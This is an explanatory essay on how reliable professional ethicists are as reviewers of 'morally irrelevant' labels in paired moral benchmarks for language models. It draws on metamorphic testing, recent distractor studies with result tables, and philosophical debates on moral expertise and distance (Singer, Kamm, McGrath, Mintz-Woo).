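# How reliable is review by professional ethicists in validating moral benchmark items?

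## What a reviewer is asked to certify in a paired moral test

A moral benchmark is a fixed set of test items that researchers use to measure how a language model handles moral questions. A typical item describes a situation in a few sentences and asks for a verdict, which is an overall judgment such as that an act is permissible or wrong. Scoring the answer is difficult because somebody has to decide beforehand which verdict is correct, and people disagree about many of the cases worth asking about.

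In a paired moral test, researchers give a model two versions of a case that differ in one detail and check whether its verdicts match. The test is fair only if the detail makes no moral difference, and benchmark builders sometimes ask ethicists to confirm that it makes none. (An ethicist here is someone with graduate training in moral philosophy who works in the field professionally.) The value of that confirmation depends partly on what the ethicist is confirming, which the steps of the test make clear.

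### How the test works

A paired moral test starts with an ordinary case in which an employee learns that an injured stranger will die without a $200 treatment. The employee can spare the money, and nobody else will pay. Must the employee give the $200?

The test writer then changes one feature and leaves the rest alone. This produces a paired case, two versions of one moral scenario that should differ only in that feature, called the varied feature. In one pair, the employee hears the news on a Tuesday in the first version and on a Thursday in the second. In another, the stranger lies 100 metres away in the first version and 10,000 kilometres away in the second.

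Next the author attaches an irrelevance label to the pair, meaning that the varied feature should make no moral difference. The model then answers each version in a separate conversation, so that the first answer cannot influence the second. It passes if its two verdicts match, and a mismatch is scored as an error.

Nobody thinks the day of the week affects whether the employee must pay, but moral philosophers have long disagreed about whether distance weakens a duty to help. The procedure treats both pairs identically once they have the same label.

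Software engineers call the general technique metamorphic testing. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, define its central device, the metamorphic relation, as an implication. For two inputs x₁ and x₂ and a system f, it reads:

Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂))

In a paired moral test, if the inputs are two cases that differ only in a morally irrelevant feature, the outputs should be the same verdict. This approach is appealing because nobody needs to know the correct verdict on either case. Two people who disagree about whether the employee owes the stranger anything can still agree that the answer should be the same on Tuesday as on Thursday.

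A paired moral test assumes that if two cases differ only in a morally irrelevant feature, their verdicts should match. The moral content of the test is entirely in the "if" part. A program can check whether the verdicts match, but it cannot check in the same way whether the feature is morally irrelevant. If the cases differ in a morally relevant way, the assumption doesn't imply anything about what the verdicts should be.

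A changed answer may also be due to chance, because language models often vary their answers to identical text. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) ran a test of this type on 2,939 personal dilemmas from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole". Some edits changed a trivial detail such as the weather or the time of day, much like the weekday pair. Together with other small surface edits, these changed 7.5% of verdicts. But repeat runs on the unaltered text disagreed in roughly 4% to 13% of dilemmas, depending on the model, so chance alone could account for most of the 7.5%. Sampling more answers helps. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), which also tests rewordings it classes as "morally inert", drew 300 answers per model for each version of its scenario.

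### What a wrong label does to the score

Suppose that distance does matter, so the employee must pay for the stranger 100 metres away but may decline to pay for the one 10,000 kilometres away. The benchmark then marks a model as inconsistent if it gives both correct verdicts, and passes a model that gives the same verdict twice, even though one of those verdicts must be wrong.

A few mislabelled pairs can change a ranking. Suppose a benchmark has 100 pairs, 90 like the weekday pair and 10 like the distance pair, and the difference in every pair is labelled irrelevant. Model A answers every version correctly, so it changes its verdict on the 10 distance pairs and gets an error rate of 10%. Model B ignores distance but changes its verdict on 5 of the weekday pairs, so it gets an error rate of 5%. Model B ranks higher even though it is wrong on 15 pairs and Model A is wrong on none. A developer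 who trained models to improve this score would be training them to ignore a difference that matters.

If distance does not matter, the label is correct and Model A's answers are rightly marked as errors. Until the dispute is settled, the score on those 10 pairs mostly shows which side a model's answers agree with.

Cho and colleagues offer some evidence on how often tests of this kind raise false alarms, though from tasks with no moral content, such as question answering and sentiment analysis. They ran about 560,000 tests on three language models and found violations in 18% of them on average. Three of them inspected a sample of 967 violations by hand (their introduction gives 937) and judged 62% to be real faults. The most common source of false alarms was the change to the input. For instance, one automatic misspelling turned a question about the capital of Chile into a question about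 its "apitpul", which left little reason to expect the same answer. The 62% figure does not carry over to moral tests. False alarms may be harder to recognize there, because a morally relevant difference may be less obvious than a garbled word.

Some moral test items vary details whose moral relevance is disputable. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) includes a theft case with three versions of the thief: an unemployed parent whose children have not eaten for two days, a working-class parent, and a middle-class professional. Without extended reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1 judged the theft justified for the first two and unjustified for the third. The paper describes this as "demographic variation". Many people would consider it good sense, since desperate need is a familiar excuse for stealing food and the professional is presumably in less need. A benchmark that labeled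 poverty irrelevant here would score a defensible distinction as an error.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva are more cautious about some of their own edits. One edit adds a line saying that the other party in the quarrel has done this kind of thing before. They note that a changed verdict might then be a reasonable response to new evidence, so they do not treat it as purely a failure of consistency. They do expect verdicts to stay the same when they retell a dilemma in the third person, but this edit changed 27.3% of them. That expectation is also open to challenge, because a first-person account comes from an interested party, and a reader may have some reason to discount it that does not apply when a neutral narrator reports the same events.

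### A real test with irrelevant distractors

In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) built a test around features that psychologists have reported to sway people, such as a pleasant smell or the noise of a lawnmower. They collected 60 "moral distractors", 30 short texts and 30 images, divided equally into positive, neutral and negative. A positive text describes a pleasant morning at home, and a negative one describes a foul-smelling drunk who grabs your sleeve outside a train station. They varied the presence or mood of the distractor and kept the moral case that follows it the same.

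The texts were added to items from three existing datasets. The largest part of the experiment used MoralChoice, a set of 1,367 short scenarios with two possible actions each. In 687 of these, one action is clearly preferable, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run rather than ignoring them. The other 680 are dilemmas. For scenarios where one action follows a common moral rule and the other breaks it, the score was the model's probability of picking the rule-following action, divided by its total probability of picking either action. Each scenario was run with the options in both orders, and the results were averaged.

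The table gives the averages that Shaw and colleagues report for the clear-cut scenarios with text distractors.

| Model | No distractor | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B-IT | 97.55% | 98.07% | 97.91% | 95.81% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 96.20% | 74.69% | 75.71% | 66.51% |
| Qwen3-4B | 97.98% | 99.05% | 98.79% | 86.09% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.82% | 99.71% | 99.64% | 98.75% |

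The headline result, a shift of "over 30%", comes from the Llama model, whose average probability drops from 96.20% to 66.51%. That is 29.7 percentage points, or 31% of the starting value. About 20 of those points also appear with neutral text, so most of the drop seems to come from putting a long unrelated paragraph before the question, whatever its mood. Qwen3-4B shows the emotional effect more clearly, because its average stays steady with neutral text and falls by about 12 points with negative text. GPT-4.1, by far the most capable of the four, moves by about one point. Because these figures are average probabilities rather than counts of changed verdicts, they do not translate directly into an error rate.

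All of this counts against the models only if the distractors are morally irrelevant. The texts came from a psychological database whose annotators had rated them for emotional tone, arousal and comprehensibility, but not for moral relevance, so the authors screened for that by hand. They removed stories with a moral lesson, as well as extreme events such as a death in the family, which could plausibly excuse a person from their usual duties. They also put the word "Later" between the story and the scenario to separate the two in time. They write that the notion of moral irrelevance is "highly subjective and contextual", and they do not guarantee that their distractors are irrelevant for all purposes.

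The screening looked sensible, but it covered only the stories, and whether a story is irrelevant depends on the scenario that follows it. Thirty distractor stories in front of 1,367 scenarios make 41,010 combinations. One story seems to have involved a roommate who does not care about cleanliness, which is harmless before a hit-and-run but less obviously harmless before a dilemma about what you owe a roommate.

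The wording of the MoralChoice question, "Which of the following would you do?", further complicates the label. A bad mood does not change what a person ought to do, at least in clear-cut cases, but it may well change what the person would do. Qwen3-4B's reasoning included predictions of what someone was likely to do after the unpleasant experience. If the question is read as calling for such a prediction, the distractor is relevant.

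In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) reused the same 30 texts and reached a more favourable conclusion. They asked eight newer models to list the morally relevant features of a case, with and without added noise, and used an automatic measure to score how similar the lists were in meaning. Average similarity ranged from 0.80 to 0.86 across the models, compared with about 0.61 for lists from unrelated cases, although the number of features listed often changed. The two studies used different models and asked for different outputs, so their results do not directly contradict each other. Both studies assume that the texts are irrelevant, so neither result is evidence that they are.

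### What the sign-off covers

A sign-off is a reviewer's recorded approval of an irrelevance label. It bundles together two claims that call for rather different skills.

The more mundane claim is that the two versions differ only in the varied feature. This is easy to get wrong. In the distance pair, if the stranger is 10,000 kilometres away, a reader may wonder whether the money will arrive in time or whether somebody closer could help. Unless the text rules out these doubts, they could explain a changed verdict instead of the distance itself. A careful reader with no philosophical training can catch many of these problems. When two reviewers audited 100 of the altered dilemmas in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, both judged that all of them kept the core conflict, and 94% passed every check. The remaining problems were minor, such as an awkwardly placed sentence.

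The other claim, which is a moral judgment, is that the varied feature by itself has no moral weight in this case. *Position* (2026), a critique of current evaluations of moral reasoning in AI, points out that the field has no general method for identifying morally relevant features, so each test depends on the features its designers happened to anticipate.

An ethicist who knows the literature on duties to help will recognise that labelling distance irrelevant takes a side in a live dispute, where a designer might have thought the matter obvious. The same training may help with less famous features. Kilov and colleagues had a language model insert supposedly irrelevant details into their cases. In one published example, Anika wants to pay an agency to look after her ageing relatives instead of dividing the work among the family. The altered version makes her a nurse. One could easily argue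 that a nurse has a special reason to take on some of the care herself, or that someone who nurses all day has a better claim than most to be excused from it.

The alternatives to ethicist review are the authors' own judgment, as in Shaw and colleagues' study, ratings by laypeople (participants without graduate training in philosophy), and automatic checks. Kilov and colleagues used an automatic check alongside a review by two experts. The check required a dictionary-based score to show a lower proportion of morally loaded language after the edit. Such a score can show that "nurse" is not a morally loaded word, but not whether being a nurse changes what Anika owes her family.

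A reviewer can correctly sign off on a pair without saying whether the employee must pay the $200. A model that answers "no" to every case in the benchmark will also pass every pair. Kilov and colleagues say of their own method that stability is necessary but not sufficient for moral sensitivity. The sign-off matters mainly when a model fails a pair, because it is the reason for treating the changed verdict as a mistake.

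## Three views of what an ethicist's review is worth

The weight an ethicist's approval deserves depends on how training in moral philosophy affects a person's judgment. Philosophers have argued about this for more than fifty years, often with medical ethics and public policy in mind, and their arguments apply fairly well to benchmarks.

Some think ethicists are better than other people at answering moral questions, which would make an ethicist's approval of a label evidence that the label is correct. Sceptics think an ethicist's approval deserves no more trust than anyone else's. Others value ethicists for their ability to find reasons, and think they can be useful reviewers even if they are no better at reaching verdicts.

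### Ethicists as expert judges

In the mid-twentieth century, many leading philosophers said they had no moral guidance to offer. Singer (2015) recalls two of them in *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism*. A. J. Ayer held that moral judgments express attitudes and so cannot be true or false, which left moral philosophers only the job of analysing them. C. D. Broad wrote that moral philosophers had "no special information" about right and wrong that the general public lacked.

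Peter Singer (1972) argued the opposite in *Moral Experts*. He was responding to Gilbert Ryle, who claimed that knowing right from wrong is a matter of caring about the difference. Ryle reasoned that a person can stop caring about the difference but cannot forget it, and concluded that an honest man is not an expert in anything. Singer replied that honesty is simple only until it conflicts with something else. If a wealthy man overpays you, you may care a great deal about both honesty and charity and still not know whether to tell him or give the money to famine relief.

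Somebody in this position has to think, and can do it well or badly. Singer's example was whether to eat meat. A careful person would find out how much animals can suffer, how farms treat them, how a vegetarian diet affects health, and whether giving up meat would leave more food for hungry people. They would then have to combine these facts with their moral views, while watching for bias from liking meat. Singer concluded that someone who knows moral concepts and arguments well, and has plenty of time, can be expected to reach a soundly based conclusion more often than someone with neither advantage.

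This is plausible, but much of an ethicist's advantage comes from having time and information. Mintz-Woo (2025), in *How moral philosophers can help society*, objects that time is not part of expertise, since an expert cook works faster than a beginner. A reviewer who has to approve 300 pairs in an afternoon has little time anyway, and a short invented case leaves few further facts to look up. The remaining advantage is familiarity with moral concepts and arguments, which does seem useful for spotting a bad irrelevance label.

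A later argument for trusting philosophers, now called the expertise defence, was a reply to experiments on laypeople. The experiments found that laypeople's judgments about moral cases can shift with the order in which they read the cases (an order effect) or with wording that leaves the facts the same (a framing effect). Critics inferred that the judgments philosophers use to build theories may be equally unreliable. Thomas Grundmann, Joachim Horvath, Kirk Ludwig and Timothy Williamson all offered versions of the defence, arguing that biases in laypeople's judgments do not discredit philosophers' judgments, because training protects against such biases.

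Defenders often support this with comparisons to other fields. Ludwig (2007), in *The Epistemology of Thought Experiments*, argued that surveys of laypeople give no good reason to doubt the traditional method, and he pointed to mathematics. Most people would guess that there are fewer even numbers than whole numbers. Mathematicians know that the two collections are the same size, and nobody trusts them less because other people guess wrong. Williamson made a similar comparison with physics. Untrained undergraduates are bad at laboratory experiments, but nobody expects physicists to stop work and investigate their own laboratory skills.

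Jesper Ryberg criticized these comparisons in 2013, and Rini answered him in *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence*. Ryberg observed that beginners usually have no immediate opinion about a difficult chess position or mathematical proof, but answer at once when asked about a difficult moral case. If the ability to judge such cases came from philosophical training, he argued, untrained people should have no immediate answer, as in chess. Rini replied that untrained people also have confident opinions about how objects move, what is making them ill and whether a defendant is guilty, yet most of us still think that physicists, doctors and judges know better.

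Another of Ryberg's objections is harder to answer. A chess player learns whether a plan was good by winning or losing, but a philosopher who rejects a theory because it implies something that seems wrong rarely finds out whether the rejection was correct, because that impression was itself the evidence. Years of making such judgments may therefore have taught the philosopher nothing about making them well.

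Rini replies first that philosophers do check their judgments about single cases. They compare each judgment with general principles and with judgments about other cases, and adjust one or the other until they fit, a method John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. She also thinks that physics, medicine and law work in much the same way. Scientists test observations and theories against each other, and lawyers test a ruling against precedents and principles.

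The comparison with law is reasonable, but medicine seems different. A patient who gets the wrong drug may die whatever theory the doctor holds. Rini anticipates this point in a footnote and answers that scientific observations also depend partly on theory. They do, but a doctor still has a much better chance than a philosopher of discovering a mistake.

Musschenga (2010), in *The epistemic value of intuitive moral judgements*, describes a proper test of moral judgment as one that needs agreed criteria. If a team of doctors agrees that a donor heart should go to the patient who needs it most, researchers can check who picks that patient. But people do not agree on the criteria for deciding whether to genetically modify animals to produce medicines, so nobody can check who judged that question better. Paired cases raise the same difficulty, since researchers could easily test ethicists on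 the weekday pair, but nobody needs an ethicist to judge it.

Even if Rini's replies succeed, they show only that critics cannot infer that philosophers judge badly from the fact that laypeople do. Nado notes in *Philosophical expertise* that much of the wider debate has been about who bears the burden of proof. Williamson puts it on anyone who wants to overturn an established method. For a benchmark, the burden seems to fall on the builder. A builder who publishes a sign-off as evidence for a label is making a positive claim about the reviewer's judgment and should have some support for it.

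Direct tests have provided little evidence for the expertise defence. Horvath later ran one himself with Alex Wiegmann, and their guest post on the blog Daily Nous, *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, reports that moral philosophers are not immune to framing effects. Some defenders now make a narrower claim. *Philosophical expertise under the microscope* argues that the defence can be partly vindicated once philosophers distinguish the kinds of expertise that different parts of their work require.

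Even so, most philosophers seem to side with Singer. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise* (Niv and Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2022) surveyed 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries. The vast majority believed that moral expertise exists and that philosophical training and experience help people acquire it. They widely accepted that philosophers are better at analysing moral problems. Most also thought philosophers are better at judging them, though opinion was more divided on this, and they commonly saw the two abilities as going together. Their answers varied with their age, their public involvement, whether they worked in moral philosophy and whether they belonged to the analytic tradition.

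These are philosophers' opinions of their own profession, and members of most professions think their training has some value. The results are also in some tension with the interviews in *Philosophers in research ethics committees*, whose subjects did not see themselves as ethics experts, a term they seem to have taken to mean people who know better than others what is right. But they broadly agreed that their background, which was why they were on the committees, gave them some useful competencies. A philosopher like this might approve a label without claiming any special knowledge of the right answer, but the benchmark's users could easily take the approval as a claim to such knowledge.

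### Reasons to give ethicists no special trust

The distance pair shows why disagreement worries the sceptics. Most people think it would be seriously wrong to let a child drown in a shallow pond to save an expensive pair of shoes but, as Singer points out, most do not condemn somebody who fails to save a child in a distant country at a comparable cost. He has examined several ways of reconciling these beliefs and thinks they all fail, so he would presumably approve labelling distance as irrelevant. Other moral philosophers with similar training and the same information think that people nearby have a stronger claim on our help, so they would reject that label.

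Sarah McGrath discusses disagreements of this kind in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Expertise* (2008). She argues that your belief is not knowledge if another person denies it and you have no more reason to think they are mistaken than to think you are. Many beliefs about contested moral questions are in this position. If she is right, an ethicist who approves the distance label does not know that it is correct, even if it is.

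One obvious objection to McGrath's principle is that able philosophers disagree about it too, so by its own standard nobody knows that it is true. But a sceptic about sign-offs doesn't need the principle. If two equally qualified reviewers would give opposite answers about a pair, the label depends on which of them the benchmark builder happened to hire. This argument is much weaker against labels that nearly all ethicists would approve, which surely include the weekday label.

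Michael Cholbi raised a different difficulty, the credentials problem, in 2007. To tell whether somebody gives good moral advice, you need to know which advice is correct, so people who need an expert can't identify one. Mintz-Woo accepts a version of this. He writes that even if one group of people held true moral beliefs more often than others, there would be no generally reliable way to find out which group it was. A good mechanic is much easier to identify, because you can tell whether the car starts without knowing anything about engines.

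Benchmark builders usually look for reviewers with doctorates and publications. Philosophers grant both mainly for careful argument, and try not to let agreement with the conclusion affect their decision. Singer says he and his colleagues grade student essays this way. So a doctorate in ethics is decent evidence that somebody argues well and knows the literature, but weaker evidence that their moral conclusions are true.

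Outsiders can arguably judge an adviser indirectly, by checking whether the adviser has the facts right, avoids contradictions and gives reasons that make sense. These checks help to rule out bad advisers, but two ethicists who disagree about distance may both pass all of them.

David Archard argued in 2011 that moral philosophers are not moral experts. They build their theories largely on common-sense morality, the basic moral beliefs that ordinary people already hold and live by, so he thought it would be odd for them to claim moral insight that those people cannot have. He found some of the usual objections to moral expertise weak. According to Rini, he dismissed the objection that practical ethics has no agreed criteria of success, because other academic disciplines have similarly uncertain criteria and people still accept that they contain experts.

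However, philosophers who start from common sense can still depart from it. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick examined common-sense morality in great detail and concluded that it needed support from utilitarianism, the theory that we should do whatever produces the most happiness overall. Singer's pond argument uses one ordinary conviction, about the drowning child, to challenge another, about distant strangers. These examples suggest that philosophers can improve on common sense by argument. That ability is less reassuring when an ethicist merely signs off on an item, because the reader has no argument to examine.

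Some scepticism may have a political source. Niv and Sulitzeanu-Kenan's follow-up to their survey, *Liberal-democratic values and philosophers' beliefs about moral expertise* (2023), found that philosophers were more sceptical about moral expertise in societies with stronger support for liberal-democratic values. They suggest that some philosophers may infer that nobody has moral expertise from the belief that nobody should have moral authority over other citizens. A correlation between societies cannot show how individual philosophers reason. But the inference would clearly be a bad one, because a democracy might have good reasons not to let ethicists settle moral questions even if they were very good at answering them.

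Edouard Machery is sceptical of judgments about cases in general. In *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* (2017), he used the experiments on order, framing and cultural differences to argue that people's judgments about many philosophical cases are unreliable, and he recommended that philosophers suspend judgment about those cases. He explained the unreliability in part by noting that the cases are often strange and separate features that normally go together. A paired case can be written to separate such features deliberately. For example, people who are far away are usually harder to help, and a reviewer may keep reacting to that difficulty even when the text rules it out.

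Machery's argument applies less well to items about everyday matters, such as a quarrel between roommates. And if ethicists' judgments about strange cases are unreliable, those of laypeople and the benchmark's builders probably are too, so leaving ethicists out would not improve the labels. A sceptic can accept this, having claimed only that ethicists deserve no special trust. But the builders then have nobody reliable to ask about the stranger pairs, and may do best to drop them.

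### Review as a check on reasons

Even Broad, who denied that philosophers had special information about right and wrong, thought they could clear up confusions in people's moral concepts and check whether people's moral beliefs fit together. Singer now says that this describes a great deal of practical ethics, including much of his own work. When he argues that two common beliefs conflict, he tells readers something worth knowing, however they resolve the conflict. They can accept that they ought to help distant strangers, or they can avoid that conclusion by deciding that it is not wrong to let the child drown.

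Mintz-Woo distinguishes two kinds of moral expert. A Strong Moral Expert knows the correct moral position, or at least reliably believes it, and can work out what follows from it given the relevant facts. A Weak Moral Expert knows a range of positions that might be correct and can work out what follows from each, but need not know which is correct. The difference resembles the one between sound and valid arguments. A valid argument's conclusion follows from its premises, and a sound argument is a valid one whose premises are also true. He thinks moral philosophers are generally well placed to be weak experts, whether or not any of them are strong ones.

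A weak expert can review the distance pair by telling the benchmark builder what different moral views imply about it, without having an opinion about which view is right. On a utilitarian view, distance makes no difference in itself, because a life saved 10,000 kilometres away is worth as much as one saved nearby. On a view that gives people special duties to their own community, distance may matter, because somebody that far away usually belongs to a different one. On a view that gives people special duties to whoever is physically near them, distance matters directly.

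This role avoids most of the sceptics' objections. If philosophers disagree, the reviewer reports the disagreement. The credentials problem also becomes easier, because the builder can assess the reviewer's reasons without knowing how good the reviewer's moral judgment is. In the case of Anika, whom an edit turned into a nurse, the reviewer might object that nurses have a stronger duty to look after their own relatives, and the builder can assess that reason directly.

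Bias may matter less here too. Mintz-Woo believes that the biases found in philosophers affect their substantive moral judgments more than their skill at drawing inferences. He cites research by Prinzing and Vazquez, who found that studying philosophy predicts stronger reasoning skills. Their earlier review of the evidence did not establish whether philosophy improves people's reasoning or attracts people who already reason well. Mintz-Woo points out that philosophers are equally valuable as weak experts in either case, and the difference wouldn't matter to someone hiring a reviewer either.

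In 1987, Kai Nielsen doubted that philosophers offer even this much. He thought they had no technique for dealing with moral problems that a lawyer, a novelist or a political scientist lacks. Mintz-Woo grants that other people can think just as carefully, but replies that philosophers know more about moral theories and how to apply them. Both points seem right. Together they suggest that ethicists should not be the only reviewers, since a nurse might well have noticed the problem with Anika's case first.

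Finding a consideration does not settle whether it counts, which is a harder problem. Suppose the test writer moves one version of the weekday pair to a Saturday. Observant Jews do not handle money on the Sabbath, so a well-read reviewer will see that the day could matter. The reviewer may also know that in Jewish law saving a life overrides the Sabbath, so the Sabbath would not excuse the employee from paying for the stranger's treatment. If the payment were for something less urgent, the day would matter to some people, and it would be unclear whether the benchmark should still call it irrelevant.

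The answer depends on which moral views the builder takes seriously. Mintz-Woo mainly considers theories that professional philosophers currently regard as possibly correct. He says he chose this standard largely for practical reasons, without assuming that it tracks the truth. The standard could easily leave out a rule that millions of religious people follow. A builder might accept that limit for a test of philosophical consistency, but it would be hard to defend for a model that the general public will use.

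Another difficulty is that Mintz-Woo was writing about public debate, in which philosophers explain what follows from different views and the public weighs those views. In a paired moral test, nobody weighs them after the review. If reviewers can only tick "approve" or "reject" when they sign off, they have to weigh the views themselves, and the test relies on their verdicts after all.

More modestly, a tick could mean that the reviewer looked for a serious moral view on which the feature matters in this case and did not find one. Its value then depends on how much the reviewer knows and how hard they looked. Approval from a careless reviewer is worth very little, but a written objection from one can still be useful, because the builder can check whether it is any good.

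Mintz-Woo also thinks that a philosopher who sits on a policy commission alone among other professionals should act as a "conduit for the discipline" and explain where the main moral positions agree and disagree. A philosopher who expects others to defend competing positions may argue for their own. By the same reasoning, a benchmark's only reviewer should flag any pair whose label conflicts with a serious moral view, even if the reviewer thinks the label is right. Several reviewers could each apply their own moral views, but this would work only if those views differed.

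### Where the views part

The choice between these views depends partly on what "irrelevant" means. If it means that a feature such as distance truly has no moral weight, confirming the label takes good moral judgment, and the value of an ethicist's review depends heavily on whether ethicists have better moral judgment than other people. If it means only that no serious moral theory gives the feature weight in this case, a well-read reviewer can do much of the checking.

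The worth of a review also depends on how often ethicists agree. McGrath's argument has little force where they do, although they might agree only because they all had similar teachers. Frequent disagreement would be a problem for a builder who relies on one expert's verdict. It would do less harm to a review that collects reasons, since the builder could use the disagreement to decide which pairs to remove.

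Reviewers' judgments also need to be stable. If a reviewer would have rejected a label had the pairs come in a different order, the approval is partly a result of the order. Such order effects are most damaging to the view of ethicists as expert judges, because the expertise defence is the claim that training protects against them. They could also be a problem for review as a check on reasons, if reviewers notice different considerations depending on what they have just read.

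Finally, ethicists may or may not do better than laypeople. If both groups would approve and reject the same labels, a benchmark builder might as well ask laypeople, who are cheaper and far more numerous. Researchers can compare how easily wording sways each group, or how many of the relevant considerations each group notices. They cannot settle which group does better by counting correct answers to contested questions, for the reason Musschenga gives.

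## What it means to call a feature morally irrelevant

Two ethicists can agree about every moral question in a paired case and still disagree about whether the varied feature is "irrelevant", because they use the word differently. A reviewer who approves an irrelevance label could be making any of four claims:

- The same-verdict claim: the feature does not change the verdict in this pair.
- The same-strength claim: the feature does not make any reason stronger or weaker in this pair.
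- The no-theory claim: no major moral theory counts the feature in this pair.
- The never-matters claim: the feature makes no moral difference in any case.

Each of these claims can be true even if the next one is false, so a benchmark builder needs to know which ones the reviewer accepted.

### Verdicts and the strength of reasons

In this debate, a reason is a fact that counts for or against an act. In the $200 example, the stranger's need is a reason to pay and the cost to the employee is a reason not to. Suppose the need weighs 60 when the stranger is 100 metres away and 55 at 10,000 kilometres, and the cost weighs 40 in both versions. The need outweighs the cost by 20 nearby and by 15 far away, so the employee must pay either way. The same-verdict claim is therefore true of this pair, but the same-strength claim is false.

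If the only question is whether the employee must pay, the benchmark's builder can fairly expect the same answer to both versions. But if the question is how wrong it would be to refuse, on a scale from 0 to 100, a model that gives a slightly lower rating for the distant stranger would be right about both versions, and the benchmark would count the difference as an error. The builder could allow small differences, but would then need reviewers to say how large a difference is justified.

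Shaw and colleagues' distractor test falls somewhere in between, because it measured the probability that a model picks the rule-following action. A model that becomes slightly less likely to pick an action when the case for it is slightly weaker is not obviously making a mistake. A test scored this way therefore arguably also needs the claim that the distractor leaves the case equally strong.

A change in price can also easily make the same-verdict claim false. If the treatment were more expensive, so that the cost weighed 57, the employee would have to pay for the nearby stranger (60 against 57) but not for the distant one (55 against 57). Some builders write one template and fill in different amounts of money. If the costs' weights were spread evenly between 0 and 100, about one version in 20 would have a cost weighing between 55 and 60, and a reviewer who had approved only the $200 version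 would not have approved those.

Whether the verdict changes also depends on how much distance matters. If distance cut the weight of the stranger's need from 60 to 30, the verdict would change even at $200. A reviewer can therefore accept the same-verdict claim while thinking that distance matters slightly, but not while thinking that it matters a great deal.

Nobody can measure these weights. Keeling, in *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, mentions John Broome's doubt that most reasons can be given a weight as precise as a number. Broome still thinks the comparison with weighing is good, and the example assumes only that a reason can get weaker without being outweighed.

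### Singer and Kamm on distance

In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), Singer argued that if you can prevent something bad without giving up anything morally significant, you ought to do it. This principle underlies his pond argument and applies regardless of where the person in need is. Singer concluded that it makes no moral difference whether the person he can help is a neighbour's child ten yards away or a stranger in Bengal, ten thousand miles away, and he did not think this needed much defence.

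More than thirty years later, Singer (2004) wrote in *Outsiders* that, as far as he knew, nobody had disputed this claim about distance in itself. He accepted that distance can matter indirectly, because you may be less certain that your help will reach the right person. But the moral philosopher Frances Kamm, who thinks distance can matter in itself, had already published an article on the question in 2000.

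Kamm writes in *The new problem of distance in morality* that the question is usually whether we have a stronger duty to help strangers just because they are near us, all other things being equal. Comparing the pond with an ordinary charity appeal is a poor test of this, because the two cases differ in many other ways. You can see the child in the pond, you may be the only person who can help, and you know that your help will work. A charity appeal goes out to thousands of people, who have to trust an organisation.

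In *Intricate ethics*, Kamm offers a much tidier pair of cases. You are visiting a foreign country where many children are drowning in a pond. You alone know about it, and you can save one child by putting the $500 in your pocket into a machine that is certain to scoop the child out. In one version you are walking past the pond, and in the other it is in a distant part of the country. Kamm expects readers to find it worse to keep the money when the pond is near, and little except distance could explain the difference. A benchmark builder who wants to test distance would do well to copy this design, because it removes doubts about whether the money will arrive in time and whether somebody closer could help.

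Kamm also offers an explanation of why distance might matter. As the University of Southampton's *Charity Obligations* summarizes her view, what is close "looms larger" from a human being's point of view, and morality allows us to act from that point of view. If we do, we acquire strong duties to help the people near us.

Someone on Singer's side could accept that nearby things seem more important to us but deny that this affects what we owe. They could add that a stranger's suffering also seems more important just after we watch a sad film about it, though we owe the stranger no more than before. Kamm's supporters could answer that if our own point of view had no moral weight, we would owe far more than most people believe we do. Singer would not see this as an objection, because he thinks morality demands a great deal.

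The two sides can agree about how people react to the two ponds, but that reaction alone can't show which side is right. Kamm treats it as evidence that distance matters, while her opponents treat it as evidence that people are easily misled by distance.

One can also agree with Kamm and still accept the same-verdict claim about the $200 pair. Nearness is not a reason to give money to somebody who doesn't need it. If it matters, it probably strengthens the reason that the stranger's need already provides, as in the example where the weight was 60 nearby and 55 far away. Saying that a duty is stronger nearby leaves open how much stronger, so the difference may be too small to change the verdict.

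If Singer is right, the same-strength claim is true of a carefully written distance pair. But the no-theory claim is about what moral philosophers believe, whether or not they are right, so it is false of the same pair if Kamm's view counts as a major theory. The no-theory claim could also be true and the same-strength claim false, if all the major theories overlook a feature that matters.

### What the main theories count

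To check the no-theory claim, a reviewer needs a list of moral theories, which usually includes four kinds. Consequentialists, of whom utilitarians are the best known, judge acts by their outcomes. Kantians ask whether you could will that everyone act on your principle. Contractualists ask whether anybody could reasonably reject that principle. Virtue theorists ask what a person of good character would do.

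The table shows roughly whether each kind of theory counts three features when everything else stays the same.

| Feature | Consequentialist | Kantian | Contractualist | Virtue theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day of the week | No | No | No | No |
| Physical distance | Not in itself | Usually not | Disputable | Disputable |
| Causing a harm rather than allowing it | Not in itself | Usually yes | Usually yes | Usually yes |

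The bottom row has the clearest example of a label that depends on a disputed moral view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, consequentialists believe that doing harm is no worse than allowing it, and almost all their opponents disagree. A consequentialist reviewer could honestly approve a label that most other moral philosophers would reject.

The entries for distance are less certain. A drowning child could reasonably reject a principle that let passers-by ignore them, and a distant child seems to have much the same complaint. A kind person may respond more readily to someone in front of them, and virtue theorists could disagree about whether this is part of kindness or a limitation of it.

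The list of theories also has problems. In *The Structure of Normative Ethics*, Kagan (1992) complains that textbooks treat utilitarianism, contractarianism (a close relative of contractualism) and virtue theory as rival answers to the same questions, when he thinks they address different concerns and could in principle be combined. A contractualist, for example, has a test for principles and has to apply it before knowing which features count, so two contractualists could easily produce different lists of relevant features.

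Kamm does not fit neatly into any column because she relies heavily on judgments about carefully constructed cases. A reviewer who checked only the standard versions of the four theories could approve the distance label and overlook Kamm, its best-known opponent. The builder also has to decide how much support makes a view "major". The next section covers the share of philosophers who hold each theory, which helps with that decision.

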